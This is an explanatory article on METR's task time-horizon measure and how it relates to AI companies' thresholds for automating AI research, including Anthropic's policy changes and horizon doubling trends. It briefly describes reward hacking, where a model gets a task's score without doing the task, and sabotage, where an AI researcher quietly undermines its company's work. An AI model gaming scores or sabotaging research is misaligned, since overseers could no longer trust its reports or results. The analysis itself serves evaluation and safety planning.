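# Converting AI task time horizons into thresholds for automating AI research

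## How a task time horizon is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through many steps on its own. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person four hours. People who want to know how soon AI might take over AI development follow this measure closely, but AI companies have not always written their safety policies in hours. For some time, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined a threshold as full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Applying time horizons to such a threshold requires working out which horizon, if any, would show that AI can do the whole job.

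METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the method in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a single scale that could cover models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the agents of 2025. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty and stop being informative once models solve nearly everything in them. David Rein, a co-author, told Filan (2026) in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that researchers had been left to compare benchmarks by intuition. The paper uses the time humans take to complete tasks as the common scale.

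To measure a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then runs the agent several times on each task, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent.

### The tasks

The first task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks from one minute to 30 hours long. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering problems from machine learning research, each of which should occupy an expert for about eight hours. The remaining 66 were "software atomic actions", single steps of between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these because GPT-2 and GPT-3 are too weak to register on anything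 longer. Kwa and colleagues give five examples:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four file names belongs to a shell script |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
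| 8 hours | Write custom GPU code to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster |

Of the tasks in the suite, those from RE-Bench are closest to AI research. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and must restore as much of the model's performance as it can. In another, it must predict the best balance between model size and number of training steps for a training run, but it can experiment only with runs that use less than a fiftieth of the computation. A junior researcher might well spend a day on either task. The suite contains very few RE-Bench tasks, though, and most of it is ordinary software work.

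Every task has written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. Automatic scoring makes it feasible to run an agent hundreds of times, but it excludes work whose quality only a person can judge. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A single long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

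Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks, made up of 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 short actions (Alexander Barry, research note for METR, 2026). METR announced that the new version raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it still warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

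### The human baselines

The "human time" in the definition depends on who was timed and under what conditions. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the very short tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead and some of these tasks take less time than that. Kwa and colleagues drew on over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours of work.

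A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times vary by multiples, and one very slow person would otherwise dominate. In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25 percent higher. For RE-Bench, METR instead fixes the length at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

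The calculation excludes failed human attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise, some seem to have got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up early to try a more promising task. But a task that half the people abandon is probably harder than the other half's times suggest, so the recorded lengths are likely too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

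METR also used its method to measure the time horizon of the human professionals who attempted the tasks. Their horizon was about an hour and a half, although they were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, for the same reasons that led them to exclude failures. It still complicates any attempt to equate an eight-hour horizon with an employee who works an eight-hour day.

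When nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate may rest on test runs of the task or on measured times for similar tasks. In the first suite, 21 tasks depended on such estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent statistical study from the University of California, Berkeley, puts the share in the current suite at 29 percent. Estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The strongest agents now have time horizons in this range, and any comparison with a research job has to use it. Barry checked earlier estimates against the times people later achieved, and concluded that about 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The corresponding factor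 for a single timed attempt is about three.

The baseliners also start each task with little or no knowledge of the project. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer without that background. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One repair that took a maintainer five minutes took a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. An entry-level researcher also starts without background in the project, but after some months on the job would do many of the same tasks in a fraction of the recorded time.

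Filan raised a more basic objection to Rein about using time to measure difficulty, which is that it ignores how much expertise a task requires. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for people who know how, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Many benchmarks already test rare knowledge, and models did very well on them while still failing at everyday errands. He hoped that time would track something closer to the number of steps an agent can string together, but conceded that this was speculative. That seems the right thing to measure when asking whether AI can replace a worker, since a worker's day consists largely of such strings of steps.

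### Running the agent and fitting the curve

To test a model, METR puts it in a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. METR adjusts the scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks, then runs the model six independent times on each task in the real suite (about eight in the original paper), with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may produce. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the model gets the score without doing the task, and correct the results. METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

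The curve is a logistic function, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and b is a slope that sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half. METR's version uses natural logarithms, which only rescales b.

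For an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.7, a one-hour task gives log2 4 − log2 1 = 2, so the exponent is −1.4, exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, and the probability of success is 1/1.25, or about 80 percent. For a 16-hour task, the difference is −2, exp(1.4) is about 4, and the probability is about 20 percent. With this slope, each halving of the task's length roughly doubles the odds of success, from even at four hours to two to one at two hours, four to one at one hour and eight to one at half an hour.

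Four-to-one odds are an 80 percent chance of success, so this agent's 80 percent horizon is one hour. With the same 50 percent horizon, a steeper slope of 1.4 would make the 80 percent horizon two hours, and a shallower slope of 0.35 would make it about 15 minutes. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

For each model separately, METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Tasks are grouped into families (one consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes), and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the fit. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs. The resulting intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

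The 50 and 80 percent horizons are both read from one fitted curve with only two parameters, so better results on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, and changed them so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted slope shallower, so the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

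The formula also assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as the logarithm of human time rises. This holds fairly well over the suite as a whole. In the original data, human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results with a flexible curve in place of the straight line. The curve was close to straight except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was hardly harder for the models than a two-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the straight-line trend should continue for tasks longer than those in the suite, but a conversion from hours to jobs that relies on such tasks assumes that it does.

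A 50 percent success rate could mean that an agent always passes half of all tasks of a given length, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. In 83 percent of model-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60 percent if runs were independent. An agent with a four-hour horizon therefore does some kinds of four-hour task reliably and others never, and retrying helps less than the 50 percent figure suggests.

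### Common misreadings

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, with human hours as the unit. Kwa, in a note for METR, describes it as the amount of "serial human labor" an AI can replace at a 50 percent success rate, meaning work whose steps have to follow one another. It does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, since an agent might run all night and still fail at a task that takes a person two hours. It also does not measure how long the agent takes to do a task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things.

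The suite covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not directly measure performance on two-hour tasks in other fields. When METR applied the method elsewhere, horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

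A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an agent can do. METR rejects the inference that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do any job worked in eight-hour days. The eight hours measure how long tasks in a few technical fields take a newcomer, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Even in software, people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than an agent's horizon. Kwa points out that some work, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

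Kwa argues that converting a horizon into an actual gain in research speed would require data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves when they do a task of a given length with an agent of a given horizon. The benchmark contains no such data.

Horizons of months or years are the hardest to interpret, and comparisons with a whole job tend to involve horizons that long. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do that person's job with no supervision. The difference is large for an entry-level researcher, who gets a lot of feedback. Kwa concludes that there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks at the time involved interaction with a human.

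## What would count as automating an entry-level AI researcher

The threshold's job description also leaves open how much supervision the AI gets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises stronger safeguards once the company's models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. The October 2024 version was the first to include a research job. A model would reach its single threshold for AI research if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability. In March 2025 the company split these into separate thresholds, numbered 4 and 5 in its AI research series, each with its own safeguards.

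### The entry-level researcher threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has an appendix of detailed definitions, but for the entry-level researcher it only repeats the original sentence. Readers have to work out what the qualifiers add.

"Fully" excludes the common case in which an agent does most of a job and a person does the rest. Suppose a junior researcher spends 90% of the week on code and experiments, and 10% deciding with colleagues what to do about odd results. An agent that can do only the code and experiments doesn't meet the threshold, however well it does them.

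Setting the threshold at entry level makes it easier to reach. Senior people usually pick a junior researcher's projects and comment on the results, so the AI can presumably have that help too. This partly answers Kwa's question about whether a long horizon implies working with or without a manager's feedback. For a fair comparison at this threshold, the AI should get about as much guidance as a new employee.

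"Remote-only" excludes anything that requires being physically present. The job still includes messages, video calls, code review and shared documents, so the AI has to be able to work with other people.

The phrase "at Anthropic" ties the threshold to one employer's code and hiring standards, which makes the threshold change over time. Junior researchers at an AI company work with the company's own models, so their job changes as the models improve. Someone hired in 2024 to write training code might spend 2026 directing agents that write it. The wording doesn't specify which of these jobs the AI has to take over.

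The same policy gave one figure in hours, for a checkpoint that Anthropic set below both research thresholds. A model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Until then, Anthropic could treat the thresholds as out of reach. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic had to start testing for the thresholds themselves. Anthropic could therefore use task length to rule out that a model matched a junior researcher, but never used it to confirm a match.

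### How staff applied it

By early 2026 the checkpoint was no longer much help, and Anthropic relied mainly on asking its employees. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level (L4) researcher within three months, given improvements to scaffolding and tooling. Respondents were to say yes if they thought this was more than 50 percent likely.

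This is more specific than the policy's wording, but more lenient in one respect, because a model that could not yet do the job would still count if a few months of ordinary engineering would get it there. The 50 percent is a respondent's confidence that the whole replacement would work. It is unrelated to the 50 percent in a time horizon, which is the share of tasks the model would pass.

Anthropic did not fix in advance how many yes answers would show that a model had passed the threshold. It expected such a model to get many, from most or all of Anthropic's research areas. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate.

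Eleven of the 16 said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the five who said yes had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this. For example, a respondent might also doubt that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic followed up with all five and found that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so it reported the final count as zero out of 16.

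The follow-up was reasonable, but the system card doesn't describe one with the 11 people who said no, so any mistaken "no" would have gone unnoticed. The definition was also loose enough that even people who work alongside L4 researchers did not all interpret "replacement" the same way.

Their comments are more useful than the count because they describe parts of the job that a list of tasks would miss. Staff said the model could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity by itself, and did not understand the organization's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. They also said it lacked taste in finding simple solutions and was slow to revise a plan when new information came in. But several thought it had enough "raw power" for the grade, and said it sometimes finished a week's worth of L4 work in less than a day with some handholding.

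### From a job to a rate of progress

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes that the entry-level threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy without that threshold. The timing suggests that Anthropic dropped the threshold partly because it was hard to judge.

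Another reason is probably that the threshold had served two purposes. Anthropic's main worry at that level was sabotage, since an AI that can do a researcher's work inside the company might also quietly undermine it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) deals with sabotage separately and defines the danger by how heavily people rely on AI systems and what those systems can access, so it doesn't need a threshold based on a job title.

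For automated research, version 3.0 kept only the idea of acceleration. A model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic had estimated that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of three. Multiplied together, these factors give about 35-fold progress a year. Because progress compounds, two years of it in one would be 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold.

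Some readers took the new wording to mean that researchers would be twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities, a much higher bar. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also added a second way for models to cross the threshold, by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

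Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the replacement route and tightens the acceleration route, which now has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. "Sustained" means over at least three model generations.
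2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

The comparison with the past is new. The April wording compared progress only with the rate expected without AI. Suppose that capabilities used to grow ninefold a year. A chip shortage would now have slowed growth to threefold, but AI researchers keep it at ninefold. Nine is three squared, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the April condition holds. But progress is no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic explained in the July changelog that it would not count such a case, because AI might keep offsetting the slowdown without progress ever accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement,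 in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The words "or expects" also matter because they let the company cross its threshold on a forecast. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic did so in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

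Converting a time horizon into "an entry-level researcher at Anthropic" therefore means using a threshold that Anthropic has retired. That threshold is still a natural milestone, and Anthropic allows for earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder safeguards. But a model that meets the retired threshold may not meet the current one.

### Definitions used by others

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. At the "High" level, a model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At the "Critical" level, AI research is fully automated. OpenAI would recognize this either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generation's worth of model improvement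 takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The automation level is stricter than Anthropic's entry-level threshold because such teams include senior researchers.

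In its late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's criterion was AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or that otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. It argued that a tenfold speed-up would require close to full automation of engineering with very little oversight. In at least some areas, reading, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write the code without AI. If checking takes a fifth of the writing time, an agent that writes code instantly still makes its user at most five times as fast.

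On her blog Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a test that doesn't require a job description. She would count AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. She admits the figure is arbitrary and compares it with three milestones. AI is "adequate" when research could continue at all without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when research would go faster without the people. The 25 percent threshold is somewhat beyond parity.

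Cotra's comparison with farming shows why the share of work done by machines is a poor guide to whether people are still needed. She estimates that modern agriculture would lose well over 90 percent of its yields without machines, but it would lose all of them without people, because tractors need people to operate them. Similarly, an AI company could have agents write nearly all its code and still come to a halt without its staff.

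### Tasks, jobs, labor and progress

These definitions mix four claims: that AI can complete tasks, that it can replace someone in a job, that it multiplies the output of the people who remain, and that it speeds up AI progress. Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

A model can complete long tasks and still be unable to replace a person, as Opus 4.6 showed. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up takes an expert about 40 hours, and the model achieved 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. By this measure it did more than a week's expert work, yet no one in the final survey count thought it could replace an L4 researcher. It also fell short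 on another task rated at 40 hours, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much labor uplift is needed to double the rate of progress. Capabilities improve through larger training runs and better algorithms, and more research labor directly helps only with the algorithms. In an example that Anthropic uses to explain "double", compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of gains into one, which is an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

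Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute fixed, tripling the pace takes nine times the labor. Her range for the speed-up in algorithmic progress is two to three times, which gives a labor uplift of about four to nine times. The uplift has to grow to sustain the faster pace, because the easier ideas run out sooner. After several months of faster progress, she puts it at perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

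The amount of labor required depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labor had an exponent of one third instead of one half, a threefold speed-up would take 27 times the labor, and with two thirds it would take only about five times. Time horizons provide no information about that exponent.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from having ten times the staff, who would get in each other's way, so labor uplift is hard to express as a number of replaced employees.

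The table shows which definitions one could, at least in principle, restate as a length of task.

| Definition | What it is about | Could hours of task length express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's former checkpoint | Completing tasks | Yes, two to eight hours |
| Anthropic's former entry-level researcher threshold | Replacing a job | Partly. Hours can describe assignments, but not teamwork, priorities or the amount of supervision |
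| Anthropic's current threshold, replacement route | Replacing all research staff | Partly. It also depends on cost and on choosing what to research |
| Anthropic's current threshold, acceleration route | Accelerating progress | No |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Multiplying labor | Partly. Hours can describe the assistant's ability, but not what researchers gain from it |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Replacing researchers or accelerating progress | Partly for the superhuman researcher, not for the fivefold speed |
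| Google DeepMind's automation level | Replacing a team | Partly, with the same gaps as for a single job |
| Google DeepMind's acceleration level | Accelerating progress | No |
| METR's tenfold criterion | Multiplying labor | No. It depends on how long people spend instructing and checking |
| Cotra's dismissal test | Replacing all technical staff, judged by progress | No |

Only the checkpoint converts directly into a time horizon threshold, and it was not meant to show that AI could do the job. For definitions marked "partly", a long enough horizon might be necessary, but other evidence is also needed. For those marked "no", a horizon can still help predict when AI will meet them, but only with a model of how task performance translates into faster research.

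### Hard cases

An AI might do all the coding and run all the experiments while people choose the research directions. This AI would meet the old entry-level threshold if junior researchers at Anthropic only carried out other people's ideas. The survey suggests that they do more than that, since staff counted understanding priorities as part of the job. The AI clearly does not qualify under the replacement route in the current policy, because choosing directions is central to a research scientist's job. By METR's criterion, the answer depends on how people spend their time. If coding and experiments took up 90 percent of a researcher's day, handing them over entirely would make that researcher ten times as fast, but if they took up 75 percent, the researcher would be only four times as fast. Under Cotra's test, the answer depends on how well the AI would choose directions if it had to. It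 might manage for months by following plans the staff left behind, and Cotra does not specify how long the company has to run without staff.

A second AI succeeds at every task a junior researcher gets, but someone has to review everything it does. Its time horizon would be very long, because METR scores the finished work and does not count the time spent checking it. Needing review doesn't disqualify it as an entry-level researcher, since senior colleagues check new employees' work too. It could fall short by needing more checking than a new employee does, but Anthropic's wording doesn't specify how much is acceptable. It would probably fail METR's criterion, though, because reviewing everything in detail uses up more than a tenth of the time saved.

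The result of Cotra's test in this case depends on why people review the AI's work. Dismissing the reviewers would hurt progress if they are correcting the AI's mistakes, but would make little difference if they are there only because people cannot yet be sure that it doesn't make any. An AI could therefore become capable of replacing junior researchers well before anyone is willing to let it.

Finally, an AI might replace no one and still double everyone's output. The Opus 4.6 survey came close to this case: the median estimate of the productivity gain was 100 percent, and the final count for replacement was zero. Such an AI fails the entry-level threshold but may well reach OpenAI's "High" level, since a capable assistant could plausibly double a researcher's output. If it doubles effective research labor, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast under Cotra's square-root assumption.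 If compute growth stays the same and used to account for half of all progress, as in Anthropic's example, overall progress is only about 20 percent faster.

The conclusion changes if "output" means the company's overall rate of progress rather than its researchers' work. Doubling that rate could meet both conditions of Anthropic's acceleration route, even if every junior researcher kept their job.

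## How fast horizons double and what that implies for dates

People who agree on a required horizon, the measured horizon they consider enough for a given degree of research automation, still need a growth rate to put a date on it. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months, depending on the tasks and years included. Using METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months instead of seven brings the projected date for a horizon of one working year forward by almost two years.

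### METR's estimates

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They said growth might have sped up in 2024. METR recalculated the trend in early 2026, when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, and again in November.

| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time (95% interval) |
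|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.0 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Early 2026 | 1.0 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| Early 2026 | 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| Early 2026 | 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days |
| Early 2026 | 1.1, plus 1.0 results for the three oldest models | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| Early 2026 | 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Early 2026 | 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |
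| November 2026 | 1.1 and TH2 together | up to late 2026 | about 3.6 months |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated AI research, attributes the interval of 162 to 223 days to version 1.1 of METR's task suite, but METR lists it under version 1.0. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the newer suite, so the 196-day doubling time for version 1.1 uses their results from the older one. The two suites agree on the long-run trend partly because they share these earliest data points.

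Kinniment and colleagues based the November figure on the 1.1 tasks combined with a harder set called TH2. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the 89 and 131 days that METR had already found for recent models, so it confirms the faster pace but does not show a further acceleration.

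Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in annual growth. Horizons that double every seven months grow a little more than threefold a year. Those that double every 131 days grow sevenfold, and those that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold.

### What changed in the tasks and in the models

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR switched to version 1.1, the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. Over the 32 months between these two models, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that this is bound to happen without a rigid rule for selecting tasks. It also changed the software that runs the agents, but this had a relatively small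 effect.

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons up to early 2025 mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In 2024, companies also began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures, including its own index of many benchmarks, clearly accelerated around that time, so the faster pace is not just a product of METR's tasks.

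The speedup may still be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America reports that the November update also included some tasks that call for judgment, and that models did worse on them.

### Single measurements near saturation

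The horizon of the newest model is usually the least certain point on the graph. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to just under 12 hours. The software had penalized steep slopes, which made the fitted curves too shallow and strong models' horizons too long. According to Barry's note for METR, the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

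The remaining uncertainty was much larger than the correction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is about 13 months of progress at the November rate and 25 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

The interval is so wide because of saturation, which means the model completes so many of the suite's tasks that its horizon can no longer be measured well. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. No task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the curve beyond that length.

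Barry also tried other reasonable ways to analyze the same results:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Fit a different kind of curve | up to about 35% shorter |
| Cap recorded task lengths at eight hours | roughly 10 to 15% shorter |
| Adjust for random error in task lengths | perhaps 25 to 40% shorter |

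The first result mostly reflects Opus 4.6's unusually high scores on the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The last adjustment is the most speculative, but its direction makes sense. When measurements are noisy, the largest ones tend to be too large, so METR has probably overestimated how long many of its longest tasks take.

All four changes make the horizon shorter, which suggests that 12 hours was too high. This matters less for the trend, because a 35 percent cut removes 0.6 of a doubling, while about 7.7 doublings separate Opus 4.6 from the first GPT-4.

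Calculating growth from two individual models is also risky. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice the fitted figure, but starting from the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval gives four months. The two figures also come from different tasks, the 12 hours from a nearly saturated suite and the 27 from harder tasks.

Cotra's forecasts have the same problem. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. After seeing the Opus 4.6 result, she called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27-hour horizon reported in November is close to her January forecast, but she was forecasting performance on tasks like those in the older suite, so the November figure does not show which forecast was more accurate.

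### How well the trend holds up

Two independent reanalyses support the growth rate but not the precise number of hours. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it rests on one person's attempt or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (November 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these human baselines, which widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

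The doubling time is more robust to measurement error than the horizons themselves because it depends only on their ratios. If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones.

Two errors of this sort are plausible. First, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. That would make long tasks look too short relative to short ones, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reports. Tom Cunningham of METR, whom Kwa cites, raises the second possibility. Most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths, so a consistent bias in the estimates would distort the acceleration seen in 2025. If the bias doubled Opus 4.6's horizon and left GPT-4's unchanged, correcting it would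 remove one of the 7.7 doublings between them and lengthen the doubling time by about 15 percent, which is not enough to restore the seven-month trend.

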